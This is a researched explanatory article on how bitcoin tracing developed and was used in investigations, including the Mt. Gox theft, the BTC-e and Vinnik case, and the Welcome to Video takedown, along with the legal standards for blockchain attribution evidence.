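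The accuracy an attribution needs depends on how investigators plan to use it. Even a multi-input cluster with no other evidence is good enough for a lead. Investigators can use it to decide which exchange to ask or which payments to examine next, and they can drop the lead if the records contradict it. A mistake usually means wasted time and some intrusion into a stranger's financial records.

Search warrants require more, because a judge must find probable cause, a fair probability that the search will turn up evidence of a crime. Norton Rose Fulbright's *When Blockchain Analytics Meet the Daubert Test* stresses that this standard "differs materially" from the test for expert testimony, and quotes an appeals court that had never required a warrant application to meet Daubert. Most of the earlier decisions on blockchain analysis were about warrants. In one of them, *In re Search Multiple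 Email Accounts* (Faruqui, 2021), a magistrate judge in Washington questioned the government and then accepted such analysis as grounds for searching email accounts in a money laundering investigation. Such a decision shows that the tracing was good enough to justify looking for more evidence, so lawyers overstate it when they cite it as proof that a court has validated the software.

The government can also seize property before trial on probable cause, and mistakes are harder to undo at this stage. Sterlingov showed that he needed the Kraken money for his defence, and Moss still refused to release it. Someone whose funds are frozen because of a wrong label may need an expert to challenge the label, and may no longer be able to pay for one.

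A precision of 0.36 is too low to support a seizure on its own. If only about a third of a cluster's contents match the named company's records, being in the cluster doesn't make it probable that an address belongs to that company. A checked commercial label is a much better basis, given the results for the three seized services. The strongest basis is an address that an investigator has confirmed directly, such as with a test payment. Müller and colleagues argue that prosecutors and judges should consider how much the heuristic's reliability varies between companies and between measures, whether they use a cluster to support suspicion, a preliminary seizure or a conviction.

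After a conviction, prosecutors need to show only that property is more likely than not to be forfeitable, but the conviction itself requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. *Safeguarding the Evidential Value of Forensic Cryptocurrency Investigations* (2019) warned that wrong clusters could lead to missed or even false convictions, and an average accuracy figure can't remove that risk in an individual case. An expert can reduce that risk by showing the jury the transactions that connect each important address to the cluster, naming the rule used at each step, and explaining what evidence outside the ledger confirms the result.

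Even a perfect cluster would have shown only which addresses Bitcoin Fog used and how much money passed through them. Prosecutors also needed the account records, the forum posts, the IP addresses and the material Sterlingov had with him to prove that he ran Bitcoin Fog.

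## How did Bitcoin lose its reputation for anonymity between 2011 and 2016?

When the mixer Bitcoin Fog opened in 2011, journalists and politicians were already describing ordinary bitcoin payments as untraceable. Nakamoto had warned in 2008 that transactions with several inputs would link a user's addresses, and had never promised that payments would be untraceable.

On June 1, 2011, the website Gawker published an article about Silk Road, an online drug market whose customers paid in bitcoin and connected through Tor. *Get your drugs online* (Moe, 2011) quoted Wired's version of the story, which called bitcoins "purportedly untraceable" and advised readers to buy some from an exchange such as Mt. Gox. A buyer who followed this advice would usually leave a bank record of the bitcoin purchase.

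Gawker soon added a denial from Jeff Garzik, one of Bitcoin's core developers, which Technology Liberation Front's *Bitcoin Silk Road and LulzSec oh my* (2011) reprints. Garzik explained that police could analyse the public log of transactions to find individual users, and called large illegal payments in bitcoin "pretty damned dumb". The article itself said nobody yet knew how anonymous Bitcoin was. It suggested that the hacker group LulzSec would provide a natural experiment, because it was collecting donations at a published address while the FBI hunted for it. The FBI reportedly found the group's leader through an exposed IP address, so the case did not settle the question.

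The warning didn't keep customers away. According to The Daily Dot, more than a thousand people a day registered with Silk Road in the days after the article, and the price of a bitcoin passed $10 for the first time. Silk Road had a built-in mixer, but Points, a blog on the history of drugs, reports that the site greeted users with a notice that it did not guarantee their anonymity. Outsiders often made stronger claims. The Technium, a technology blog, wrote that Silk Road used Bitcoin "to provide untraceable payments".

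### The first traces

Garzik had offered no evidence, and no public study had tested his claim until *An Analysis of Anonymity in the Bitcoin System* (Reid and Harrigan, 2011) examined every transaction up to July 12 of that year. Reid and Harrigan had expected mostly one-time addresses with few links between them. Instead, the multi-input heuristic placed about 458,000 of the 1.25 million addresses in groups of two or more. To identify some of the owners, they searched forum signatures and Twitter, and used the Bitcoin Faucet, a website that gave away small sums and published the recipients' IP addresses.

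Reid and Harrigan then studied the theft of 25,000 bitcoin, worth about half a million dollars, from a forum user called allinvain on June 13, 2011. The victim had written a program to list every address that received any part of the money, but the list had grown to more than 34,100 addresses and was of little use. They followed only the large flows. Some of the money split into two streams the day after the theft. Two days later, small sums from both streams went to four new addresses, all in the same cluster, which suggested that one person still controlled both streams. Another flow left small sums, typically 30 bitcoin, at a series of addresses that all paid the wallet service MyBitcoin on June 20.

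Reid and Harrigan called much of this evidence circumstantial and did not name a thief. But they had used only public data to find a company that might be able to name one.

Ron and Shamir (2012), in *Quantitative Analysis of the Full Bitcoin Transaction Graph*, looked for attempts to hide large sums by isolating every transfer of at least 50,000 bitcoin. They found that almost all of these transfers descended from a single transaction of 90,000 bitcoin in November 2010. The owners had passed the coins through hundreds of temporary addresses within hours, or split them up and recombined them soon afterwards. These manoeuvres stood out in a graph of the whole ledger, though they might confuse somebody checking one payment at a time.

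The clustering was much less complete. It grouped 3.73 million addresses under 2.46 million apparent owners, and Ron and Shamir learned that it had found only about a quarter of one large user's addresses. In *Peer review of "Quantitative Analysis of the Full Bitcoin Transaction Graph"*, Garzik, posting as jgarzik (2012), objected to several of the paper's details and analyses, then noted two weeks later that a revised version might have addressed some or all of the criticism.

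Neither study could check its clusters against a full list of owners. Elli Androulaki and colleagues avoided this problem by simulating a population of Bitcoin users, so they knew who owned every address. *A Fistful of Bitcoins*, by Meiklejohn, Pomarole and colleagues, reports that clustering correctly classified 40 percent of the users.

In 2012, the authorities were still unsure how traceable Bitcoin was. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite a leaked FBI assessment from that year, which listed the difficulty of identifying users as one of Bitcoin's advantages for criminals. The European Central Bank wrote that nobody knew how far money flows could be traced to a particular user.

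### Meiklejohn's test purchases

Researchers could now group addresses, but they could identify the owners of only a few groups. Sarah Meiklejohn, a doctoral student at the University of California, San Diego, and six colleagues there and at George Mason University identified more by becoming customers of Bitcoin services and noting which addresses the services used.

They opened accounts with 10 wallet services and 18 exchanges that held customers' deposits, mined until 11 mining pools had paid them, placed bets, and bought coffee, silver quarters and a used CD. They could label Silk Road's addresses by keeping a wallet there, without buying anything. They also tried four mixers. BitMix stole their money, and Bitcoin Laundry twice sent back their own coins, possibly because it had no other customers at the time.

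Meiklejohn and colleagues then used the multi-input heuristic and their new rule for recognising change to extend the names to whole clusters.

| Step | Number |
|---|---|
| Addresses on the ledger in April 2013 | 12,056,684 |
| Transactions the researchers made | 344 |
| Addresses they tagged by hand | 1,070 |
| Clusters after applying both rules | 3,384,179 |
| Clusters they could name | 2,197 |
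| Addresses in the named clusters | More than 1.8 million |

The researchers had named fewer than one in a thousand clusters, but those clusters contained about 15 percent of all addresses because large services used so many. They had also gathered more than 5,000 labels that other people had published, which they trusted less than their own.

The 1.8 million figure depends heavily on the change rule, which was hard to control. An early version merged Mt. Gox, Silk Road and several other services into one cluster of 1.6 million addresses, despite an estimated error rate of only 0.17 percent. The researchers added exceptions and removed some remaining errors by hand. They had no independent record of who owned the addresses, so some of the 1.8 million names may have been wrong. The labels for the services they had paid were much more reliable.

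### Why thieves had trouble cashing out

After labelling the main exchanges, Meiklejohn and colleagues could see whether stolen coins reached them. They followed the peel chains from the thieves' addresses in seven thefts from 2011 and 2012, and in six cases saw some of the money arrive at a known exchange. They gave totals for three of those six, which are shown here with the one case in which they found no such payment.

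| Theft | Bitcoin stolen | Bitcoin traced to known exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Betcoin, a gambling site | 3,171 | 374 (12%) |
| Bitcoinica, a trading platform, in May 2012 | 18,547 | 4,588 (25%) |
| Bitfloor, an exchange | 24,078 | 661 (3%) |
| Individuals' computers, through a trojan | 3,257 | None |

The percentages are small, but an investigator with subpoena power may need only one deposit to get an account holder's name. The Betcoin thief left the coins alone for 11 months and began moving them in March 2013, as the price was rising sharply. A payment went to the exchange Bitcoin-24 ten steps along the peel chain, and another went to Mt. Gox ten steps later. The thief who used the trojan was harder to follow, but had left 2,857 of the 3,257 bitcoin untouched.

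The researchers also examined an address that people associated with Silk Road. At its peak, the address held 5 percent of all the bitcoin in existence. Its last withdrawal, of 158,336 bitcoin, led to three peel chains. The researchers followed each chain for 100 steps and found that 54 of the 300 small payments had gone to exchanges.

Meiklejohn and colleagues concluded that exchanges had become "chokepoints". Mixers handled too little money to disguise thousands of bitcoin, and websites that introduced buyers to local sellers had too little trade to replace an exchange. Anyone converting a large sum into ordinary money would therefore need a company that could identify them, which made Bitcoin unattractive for large-scale money laundering.

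This argument applied to big thefts and was much less worrying for someone spending $66 on cannabis. It also described the market of 2013, before professional laundering networks grew. The researchers had no subpoena power, so they never learned whether the accounts belonged to the thieves. They admitted that some thieves used more elaborate methods, which left little chance of following the money with confidence.

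Still, the tracing was easy to demonstrate. In September 2013, Meiklejohn identified a payment from Forbes to Silk Road, starting with only the magazine's bitcoin address, according to Slashdot's *Researcher Spots a Drug Buy In Bitcoin's Blockchain*. One reader objected that this proved a payment but not a drug purchase, since Silk Road also sold legal goods. CoinDesk (2013) reported that by December, police forces and news outlets were asking Meiklejohn to trace coins.

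### Companies, courts and two corrupt agents

A doctoral student could not handle every request. Elliptic, founded in 2013, and Chainalysis, founded in 2014, turned this kind of work into a business.

The best-known early use of tracing in court was at the trial of Ross Ulbricht, which began in New York in January 2015, and it needed none of this software. Ulbricht had run Silk Road under the name Dread Pirate Roberts. Investigators first identified him through old forum posts, then arrested him in October 2013 while his laptop was open. His lawyers told the jury that he had created the site but soon handed it over to others.

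Ilhwan Yum, a former FBI agent, testified that he had compared the bitcoin addresses on Silk Road's seized servers with those on Ulbricht's laptop. Over about a year, 3,760 transactions had moved more than 700,000 bitcoin, worth about $13.4 million at the time, from the servers' addresses to the laptop's. These transfers were hard to reconcile with the claim that Ulbricht had left the business early, and in February the jury convicted him on all counts.

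Yum's task was far easier than Meiklejohn's because the police had the wallets at both ends, so he did not have to guess who owned an address or which output was change. The trace is therefore poor evidence of whether an outsider could have identified Ulbricht from the ledger. But it showed a jury, and people who read about the trial, that bitcoin payments could become evidence years later if police seized the right computer.

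In March 2015, prosecutors charged two federal agents who had investigated Silk Road from Baltimore. Carl Force of the Drug Enforcement Administration had written to Ulbricht undercover, posing as a drug smuggler. He also sold Ulbricht information about the investigation under another name, which he hid from the agency, but he signed one of these messages "Carl". Ulbricht paid in bitcoin, and Force put much of the money into exchange accounts in his own name.

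Secret Service agent Shaun Bridges used an arrested Silk Road employee's login to steal about 20,000 bitcoin in January 2013. He sold them through Mt. Gox, which wired about $820,000 to his shell company's investment account.

Staff at the exchange Bitstamp were the first to suspect Force, because his account activity looked odd. Tigran Gambaryan, an IRS investigator, then followed Ulbricht's payments along the ledger to Force's accounts. Bank and exchange records exposed Bridges's transfers. Both men pleaded guilty. Force received six and a half years in prison and Bridges just under six.

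Tracing mattered more in the case against Force and Bridges than at Ulbricht's trial, because the agents had concealed the payments in their official reports. Investigators still relied on Silk Road's seized records to know where to start and on the exchanges to supply the names. Both agents had cashed out through companies that knew who they were, the mistake Meiklejohn's team had described in 2013.

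### Who still believed in Bitcoin's anonymity?

Bitcoin's developers never seem to have believed it was anonymous. Like Garzik, the lead developer Gavin Andresen warned that all but the most sophisticated users should assume that others could trace their payments. The clearest statements of the belief come from journalists and organisations. WikiLeaks told donors in 2011 that bitcoins "cannot be easily tracked back to you", as Reid and Harrigan record. The Verge's *Crackdown on silk road the underground drug market* (2013) still called Bitcoin "hard-to-trace" when describing how Silk Road had stayed open.

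It is harder to know what ordinary users thought. *Deanonymizing Tor hidden service users through Bitcoin transactions analysis* (2018) collected bitcoin addresses that people had posted beside their public profiles on Twitter and the forum BitcoinTalk, and linked 125 of these people to 20 services on Tor, including Silk Road. Someone who paid a drug market from an address linked to a public profile probably didn't expect anyone to connect the two. But some of the services were much less sensitive than Silk Road, and their supporters may not have cared who knew. Some drug buyers may also have realised that their payments were traceable but assumed, with some reason, that the police wouldn't bother with small purchases.

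The reputation also persisted despite the evidence against it. Biryukov, Khovratovich and Pustogarov (2014), in *Deanonymisation of Clients in Bitcoin P2P Network*, showed how to link payments to users' IP addresses, even behind a firewall. Bitcoin's developers responded to such attacks in 2015 by changing how nodes pass on transactions. Fanti and Viswanath (2017), in *Anonymity Properties of the Bitcoin P2P Network*, found that both the old and new methods protected users poorly, but still described Bitcoin as "widely used for its perceived anonymity". *When the cookie meets the blockchain* (2017) named financial privacy as a major reason for paying with bitcoin. People who knew how much the ledger revealed would have had less reason to choose it, though wanting privacy doesn't prove that users believed Bitcoin provided it.

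Darknet markets had more to lose from a mistake. In August 2016, AlphaBay, by then the largest of them, announced that it would accept Monero, a currency designed to hide who pays whom. Monero's price rose several times over within weeks, probably as much because of speculators as drug buyers. Bitcoin remained AlphaBay's main currency. One AlphaBay customer, who had used Silk Road and several of its successors, told Vice that the police had "gotten sharper in recent years", so before buying drugs with bitcoin, the customer took an extra precaution, apparently a mixer, which cost a small percentage and took a few hours.

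## How was the Mt. Gox theft traced to BTC-e and Alexander Vinnik?

Mt. Gox, the exchange where Shaun Bridges had sold his stolen bitcoin, collapsed in February 2014. When prosecutors charged Bridges and Carl Force a year later, some people suspected that the two agents had caused the collapse. Kim Nilsson, a Swedish software developer in Tokyo who had lost money at Mt. Gox, was investigating the collapse in his spare time with a small group called WizSec. In an April 2015 report, he disagreed that the agents had caused it, because the bitcoin had begun to disappear well before 2013 (Nilsson, 2015).

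### How much went missing

Jed McCaleb founded Mt. Gox in 2010 and sold it in March 2011 to Mark Karpelès, a Frenchman who ran it from Japan. It became the largest bitcoin exchange in the world. The Big Whale's *The Mt.Gox affair* describes a leaked crisis plan from February 2014 that put the loss at 744,408 bitcoin, about 6 percent of all bitcoin in circulation. The company later raised the figure to about 850,000. It then found 200,000 in an old wallet, SecurityWeek reported, leaving about 650,000 missing.

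US prosecutors later alleged that hackers stole at least 647,000 bitcoin between September 2011 and at least May 2014 (US Department of Justice, *Russian Nationals Charged With Hacking One Cryptocurrency Exchange and Illicitly Operating Another*). This was the largest of several losses. The table is based on Nilsson's slides, *Cracking* (2018).

| Cause | Bitcoin lost (approximate) |
|---|---|
| Thieves copied a wallet file, March 2011 | 80,000 |
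| A hacker altered the customer database, September 2011 | 77,500 |
| A thief copied the main wallet file and emptied it from October 2011 | 630,000 |
| Mt. Gox credited customers with the thief's change | 30,000 |
| Karpelès's secret trading program, known as Willy | 22,800 |
| Smaller thefts, another exchange's debts and a software error | 24,600 |
| Total | 865,000 |

Customers had about 950,000 bitcoin in their accounts, and Mt. Gox should have had another 100,000 in revenue. Subtracting the losses Nilsson had found leaves 185,000, close to the 200,000 or so that remained. He had therefore probably found most of the large losses, although a check this rough could miss a theft of 10,000 or 20,000.

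### From leaked records to the thief's payments

Nilsson told McCormack (2019), in *Kim Nilsson on His Investigation Into Mt. Gox*, that he had at first suspected Karpelès and wondered whether the missing bitcoin had ever existed. Karpelès refused to share the exchange's database, but somebody had leaked some of its records in March 2014, including the dates and amounts of deposits and withdrawals.

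Nilsson searched the ledger for payments that matched these entries. If the log listed a withdrawal of 4.31762 bitcoin and somebody had paid exactly that amount at about the same time, the paying address probably belonged to Mt. Gox. Clustering then brought the total to about 2 million addresses, including some false positives from keys that the exchange shared with other people.

He could then compare the bitcoin that had left these addresses with the customer withdrawals in the log. If 1,000 bitcoin had gone to outsiders in a week and the log accounted for 900, the other 100 might have been stolen. The log was incomplete, so a missing entry did not prove theft, but the gap between the bitcoin Mt. Gox should have had and what its addresses held kept growing.

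The thief's transactions provided better evidence. Bitcoin's original software stored private keys, including 100 spares for future use, in a file called wallet.dat. Anyone who copied the file and spent from the copy would send change to the same spare addresses that the original was about to use. Once those 100 were used up, the two copies would create different addresses. Nilsson found that the change addresses in the first 100 theft transactions exactly matched the spare keys in Mt. Gox's wallet at about 21:30 UTC on September 11, 2011. He concluded that the thief had copied the file between then and October 1, when the thefts began.

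The overlap also led Mt. Gox to credit customers with some of the thief's change, because it had given them some of the spare addresses for deposits. Forty-eight customers received a total of 44,300 bitcoin and withdrew most of it without reporting the mistake. The thief still had the keys to the change, so Mt. Gox paid these withdrawals from other customers' funds.

A match across 100 addresses could hardly be a coincidence. It shows that somebody was using a copy of the file, but an employee could have made the copy as easily as a hacker. In March 2019, a Japanese court acquitted Karpelès of embezzlement and gave him a suspended sentence for falsifying data.

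The copied file held at most 100,000 keys, while Mt. Gox eventually had about 4 million. Customers' deposits therefore reached the compromised addresses less and less often, and by mid-2013 the thefts had almost stopped.

### From the stolen coins to WME

The thief sent the coins directly to a group of wallets without a mixer. WizSec's *Breaking open the MtGox case, part 1* (2017) describes how the investigators clustered these wallets' addresses and found that the wallets had also received coins from other thefts, including the Bitcoinica and Bitfloor thefts, which Meiklejohn and colleagues had partly traced. Whoever controlled the wallets had spent coins from several sources together.

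Much of the stolen bitcoin then went to three exchanges. About 300,000 reached BTC-e, and The Big Whale reports that about 191,000 went to TradeHill in San Francisco. Some of the rest returned to Mt. Gox.

BTC-e, founded in 2011, was one of the world's largest exchanges and became popular with criminals. Customers could open an account with a username, a password and an email address. They could also pay one another with "BTC-e codes", which the US Department of Justice (2023) compared to transferable gift cards in its indictment of one alleged operator. These codes changed hands without a transaction on the ledger, so an outside investigator could follow the bitcoin to BTC-e but usually no further. However, some of the stolen coins seemed to go straight into BTC-e's internal storage instead of a customer's deposit address, which made WizSec suspect a connection between the launderer and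 the exchange.

The deposits at Mt. Gox were more useful, because Nilsson had data from that exchange and could see which accounts had received the coins. WizSec linked two of the accounts to someone using the name WME online. WME had advertised "cheap coins" on the forum BitcoinTalk and often traded exchange codes. BTC-e had publicly vouched for him, saying it knew him "very well".

### Where the real name came from

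WME complained publicly after an exchange called CryptoXchange confiscated coins from him that came from the Bitcoinica theft. He posted screenshots of the dispute without noticing that they showed the name Alexander Vinnik. Nilsson spotted this in the summer of 2016, but WizSec had seen WME use many aliases and doubted that the name was real. The investigators had followed the ledger to an exchange account, and everything they found after that came from exchange data and the internet.

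US investigators already had Vinnik's name. A grand jury first indicted him and BTC-e on May 31, 2016, according to the US Department of Justice's civil complaint, *United States of America v. BTC-e* (2019). TradeHill had a copy of Vinnik's passport. Tigran Gambaryan, the IRS investigator who had traced Force's payments, connected the Mt. Gox case to WME through a shared IP address. Withdrawals from BTC-e accounts that had received Mt. Gox coins went to bank accounts tied to Vinnik. He had also claimed in emails to own the exchange.

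Vinnik usually hid his location behind a Dutch proxy, a server that passes on internet traffic under its own address. But on July 23, 2017, he accessed WME's Gmail account from a Greek IP address that had also connected to his wife's Instagram account that day. Greek police arrested him two days later.

Nilsson had been passing his findings to law enforcement, so the two investigations weren't fully independent. But the passport and bank accounts came from different sources than the screenshots, and they make a strong case for the same conclusion, that Vinnik was WME.

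### Did Vinnik steal the coins?

The evidence that Vinnik handled the stolen bitcoin does not show that he stole it. WizSec's findings, published after his arrest, described him "not as a hacker/thief but as a money launderer". The evidence against him concerned the wallets that had received the coins. Each theft transaction carried a valid signature from one of Mt. Gox's keys and would look the same whoever had the copied file.

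Nilsson doubted that one person had carried out all the thefts whose proceeds passed through these wallets, and WizSec suggested that Vinnik might simply have bought cheap coins from thieves. But the thief could have sent the coins anywhere and chose to send them straight to Vinnik, which suggests that the two had an arrangement.

According to FDIC OIG's *Russian National And Bitcoin Exchange Charged In 21-Count Indictment* (2017), US prosecutors alleged that Vinnik had received funds from the Mt. Gox hack and laundered them through BTC-e, TradeHill and other exchanges. All 21 counts concerned money laundering, related transactions or running an unlicensed money business. Prosecutors did not charge him with the hack itself.

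In June 2023, the Justice Department named two other Russians, Alexey Bilyuchenko and Aleksandr Verner, as the alleged hackers. Prosecutors had filed the charges in 2019 and kept them sealed, according to The Record's *Russian nationals accused of Mt. Gox bitcoin heist*. They alleged that in September 2011 the two men and others broke into the server holding Mt. Gox's wallets. Verner, who was 29 when the charges became public, would have been about 17 at the time of the break-in.

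Prosecutors in New York accused both men of the hack but formally charged them only with conspiracy to launder money. Prosecutors in California also charged Bilyuchenko with money laundering conspiracy and with operating BTC-e, which they said he ran with Vinnik.

In the New York case, prosecutors alleged that in 2012 the men signed a sham advertising contract with a bitcoin broker in New York. The broker wired more than $6.6 million to bank accounts they controlled abroad, many apparently in the names of shell companies, and received credit at an exchange in return. Blockchain data could not have revealed this route, because it included neither the bank transfers nor the credit. The men had allegedly laundered more than 300,000 of the stolen bitcoin through the same exchange. Prosecutors did not name it, but the amount matches WizSec's estimate for BTC-e.

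The Justice Department did not explain in its announcement how investigators had linked Bilyuchenko and Verner to the server. Neither man has stood trial in the United States, and Russia does not extradite its citizens, so the claim that they stole the bitcoin remains an allegation.

### A guilty plea and a prisoner exchange

Greece first sent Vinnik to France, where a court sentenced him to five years in prison for laundering payments extorted with the Locky ransomware. After his release he returned to Greece, which extradited him to the United States in August 2022.

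On May 3, 2024, Vinnik pleaded guilty to one count of money laundering conspiracy for his role in running BTC-e from 2011 to 2017. The US Department of Justice's *BTC-e Operator Pleads Guilty to Money Laundering Conspiracy* attributed at least $121 million in losses to him. It mentioned hacking proceeds in general but not Mt. Gox.

Vinnik faced up to 20 years in prison, but the court never sentenced him. The United States dropped the case on February 11, 2025, and exchanged him for Marc Fogel, an American teacher imprisoned in Russia. No American jury therefore heard the evidence connecting him to the Mt. Gox coins. His plea is good evidence that he knew BTC-e laundered criminal money, but it does not settle the Mt. Gox allegation.

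Another trial may reveal more about BTC-e. Prosecutors accuse Aliaksandr Klimenka of controlling the exchange. Latvian police arrested him in December 2023, and Latvia extradited him to the United States. MLex's *US trial of alleged BTC-e operator delayed again, until early 2027* reports that a San Francisco judge postponed his trial to February 2027 because of disputes over evidence. Prosecutors want to tell the jury about his relationship with a longtime colleague, presumably Vinnik, whom the United States sent home in a prisoner swap. However, The Big Whale notes that the accusations against Klimenka do not mention the Mt. Gox hack.

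### What happened to BTC-e's money

US authorities shut down BTC-e when Vinnik was arrested but did not secure all its funds. In June 2025 they asked a court in Washington to let the government keep the exchange's remaining assets. *Victims of the BTC-e Seizure for Forfeiture*, a page from a Florida law firm, reproduces the official notice.

| Asset | What the notice records |
|---|---|
| 926 bitcoin and 4,037 ether | Seized in August 2017 |
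| 929.5 bitcoin | Moved to another address on about July 31, 2017 |
| 485,705 ether | Held at one address on July 30, 2017 |
| $89.7 million, plus smaller sums in other currencies | Held at the trading firm FXOpen for BTC-e's shell company |

The notice describes only the first group of coins as seized. It gives an address and a date for the larger holding of ether, so the government may have traced that ether without having the key. BTC-e's customers had until September 2, 2025, to file claims in court.

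The government estimated that BTC-e had received at least $8.25 million from the Mt. Gox hack. For 300,000 bitcoin, that is $27.50 each, which is low by today's prices but plausible if investigators used prices from the time of the deposits. Nilsson believes the thieves cashed out as quickly as they could, so the stolen coins had probably changed hands long before the arrest.

BTC-e's operators kept access to some of its other wallets. Bilyuchenko tried to launch a successor exchange called Wex, and in September 2023 a Russian court sentenced him to three and a half years in prison for embezzlement. He claimed the oligarch Konstantin Malofeyev had pressured him into transferring the wallets missed by the US to a fund of the FSB, Russia's domestic intelligence service. Malofeyev denied this. On October 17, 2025, somebody moved about 6,500 bitcoin, then worth $694 million, from a wallet that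 had been inactive for three years. Blockchain analysts allege the wallet was linked to Bilyuchenko.

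## What did tracing contribute to the Welcome to Video arrests?

In July 2017, British police and Chainalysis began examining bitcoin payments to Welcome to Video, a marketplace for child sexual abuse material run from South Korea and reachable only through Tor. The site took bitcoin from June 2015 until police closed it in March 2018. Tracing mattered far more for finding its customers than for finding its operator.

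### The first lead

Andy Greenberg, a Wired journalist and the author of *Tracers in the Dark*, a book on cryptocurrency investigations, gave the fullest account on the podcast Darknet Diaries. Britain's National Crime Agency had charged Matthew Falder with other offences and discovered from his computer that he was a customer of Welcome to Video. Officers could open the site, but Tor hid its location.

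Jonathan Levin of Chainalysis was visiting the agency at about that time and suggested entering one of the site's bitcoin addresses into Reactor. It showed hundreds of wallets paying into a cluster of addresses. Many of the payments came straight from exchanges, and the money leaving the cluster went to only a few exchanges. Levin passed the lead to Tigran Gambaryan, the IRS investigator who had traced Carl Force's payments. Gambaryan and a colleague, Chris Janczewski, were in Bangkok, where police had just arrested the administrator of AlphaBay.

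The National Crime Agency's *337 arrested after takedown of horrific dark web child abuse site* also attributes the operation to the agency's earlier case. American officials gave a different account of how it began. Taxgirl's *IRS-CI Chased Darknet Bitcoin Transactions* (2019) reports that IRS agents learned of the site through their work on darknet markets, and Richard Downing of the Justice Department told a press conference that investigators found it by following funds on a blockchain. These accounts are partly compatible, since Gambaryan heard about the site while in Bangkok for the AlphaBay case. But if Greenberg is right, police discovered the site on a seized computer, and tracing then revealed how many people were paying it.

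The site gave each customer account its own bitcoin address, so Falder's address led only to Falder's payments until clustering connected it to the site's other addresses. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint for Forfeiture in Rem* (2019), investigators compiled a list of thousands of the site's addresses. They knew for certain that one of them belonged to the site because the site had assigned it to an undercover agent.

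### Two routes to the operator

Bitcoin withdrawn from the site had to belong to whoever ran it, because customers couldn't turn the points they bought for downloads back into bitcoin, and the site had no independent sellers to pay. Agents followed the withdrawals to two exchanges in South Korea and one in China.

The first records to arrive came from an American exchange that had handled a small part of the money. They listed an older man living near Seoul, who Janczewski thought was an unlikely operator. Further records listed Jong Woo Son, a 21-year-old with the same surname, whom investigators identified as the man's son. An undercover agent paid the site once in September 2017 and twice in February 2018. Each time, the money later moved to an account in Jong Woo Son's name, registered with his phone number and email address, according to KVIA's *How Bitcoin transactions were used to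 track down the 23-year-old South Korean*, a CNN report on the indictment.

Investigators had meanwhile found Son's home without using the blockchain. On September 1, 2017, they viewed the source code of the site's homepage, which any visitor could do by right-clicking, and saw the server's IP address. Greenberg says the preview images were loading from an ordinary internet connection instead of through Tor. The address belonged to a South Korean telecommunications provider, and investigators confirmed that the connection was registered to Son and served his home.

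In the U.S. Department of Justice's *South Korean National and Hundreds of Others Charged Worldwide*, Don Fort, then head of IRS Criminal Investigation, said that "sophisticated tracing of bitcoin transactions" had enabled agents to identify the administrator and locate the server. The sworn complaint, made public the same day, attributes the server's discovery to the exposed IP address. The complaint's account is more convincing because it gives the date and the method, and because a ledger does not record where a website's server is.

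Tracing would probably have led to Son without the IP address, since an exchange account with a name, phone number and email address is usually enough to find someone, and the server was in his bedroom. The IP address would probably have been enough too. Having both was more reliable, because someone else in the household could have been using the internet connection, and the first exchange record had named the wrong family member. Knowing that the suspect and the server were at the same address also helped the police plan the raid, as they wanted to reach the computer before Son could destroy evidence.

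South Korean police arrested Son and seized the server on March 5, 2018. They replaced the homepage with a false maintenance notice so that users would not realise what had happened.

### Why so many customers paid under their own names

The server's database linked each payment to a username and recorded what that user had downloaded. It rarely contained a real name, because opening an account required only a username and a password, and Tor hid users' IP addresses. The exchanges' records identified who had paid but not what they had received. Investigators built a case against a customer by matching the two sets of records through the payment on the blockchain.

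Investigators had begun requesting exchange records long before the raid. The same investigation produced the Coinbase subpoena that led them to Richard Gratkowski, whose appeal the Fifth Circuit rejected.

The site made this much easier by directing customers to particular exchanges, one of them in the United States. A newcomer could open an account, buy a little bitcoin and send it straight to the address the site provided. At least 7,300 payments brought in just over $370,000, an average of about $50, and few people would have gone to much trouble to disguise such a small purchase. Some may also have felt safe because the address was theirs alone and had no public link to the site, but clustering connected these addresses to it.

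Some customers took no precautions. The complaint concerns 24 exchange accounts that had paid the site, and payments from at least three of them carried incriminating memos. One memo gave the customer's username on the site. In another, the customer wrote that they had forgotten their password and signed up again. Several of the 24 accounts had also paid darknet markets such as Silk Road and AlphaBay.

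The government seized all 24 accounts. *United States of America v. Twenty-Four Cryptocurrency Accounts*, a 2020 court opinion reproduced by FindLaw, gives an idea of how good the exchanges' customer records were. Prosecutors had to notify the account holders before they could keep the money. The exchanges supplied email addresses for 23 of the holders and postal addresses for 19, and the court found that at least one notice had reached all but two holders. Nobody claimed the money. Most of the accounts seem to have belonged to the people who used them, unlike money mules' accounts.

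### When a payment was the only evidence

Before the raid, investigators often had little more against a customer than a transfer from an exchange account. Somebody might have stolen the account, or the cluster of addresses attributed to the site might have included an unrelated one. Agents therefore began with a test case against a man in Washington, whose location also allowed prosecutors there to bring the case. Border officers examined his devices when he returned from abroad and found illegal videos.

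The next suspect was a school administrator in Georgia. Janczewski told Greenberg that as he watched agents search the family's house, he hoped the tracing had led them to the right person. According to the agents, the man soon made admissions that removed this doubt.

Investigators later used the server to check the tracing more broadly. They compared a sample of payments with the site's own records and found that the payments matched users who had downloaded videos. This is strong evidence in those cases, but the complaint doesn't include the sample size or an error rate. The Justice Department's announcement mentions searches of the homes and businesses of about 92 people in the United States, but not how many searches found nothing.

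Investigators found one important suspect through an exchange's records without following his payments. Someone was posing as the site's help desk, and agents wondered whether he was a second administrator. His contact address used an email service on Tor, but a very similar address had been registered at BTC-e, whose records the US authorities now had. That user had logged in ten times, almost always through a virtual private network, but one login came from a home connection in Texas and led agents to a Border Patrol officer. They concluded that he was an ordinary user who tricked others into giving him their passwords. They also identified a child he was allegedly abusing and moved her to safety. He had not been convicted when Greenberg gave this account.

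The search for customers had a serious drawback, because the site stayed open for six months after investigators found its IP address. They chose to look first for users who might be abusing children themselves. Seizing the server at once and using its database to decide whom to pursue would have stopped the downloads sooner but might have alerted the users. It isn't clear that waiting was the better choice, though police reached some children while the site was still running.

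### Arrests, countries and rescues

These are the main figures that authorities had published by October 2019, when the United States announced the operation.

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Users arrested | 337, of whom 223 were South Korean |
| Countries with arrests | At least 18 |
| Countries that received leads | 38 |
| Children rescued from abuse | At least 23, in the United States, Spain and the United Kingdom |
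| Data seized | About 8 terabytes, with more than 250,000 videos |

News reports often report arrests in 38 countries, as does the National Crime Agency's announcement. In the American announcement, 38 is the number of countries that received leads. The U.S. Department of Justice's *This Hidden Site Has Been Seized*, the notice that eventually replaced the homepage, lists arrests in 14 countries besides the four that ran the operation, which matches CNN's total of 18.

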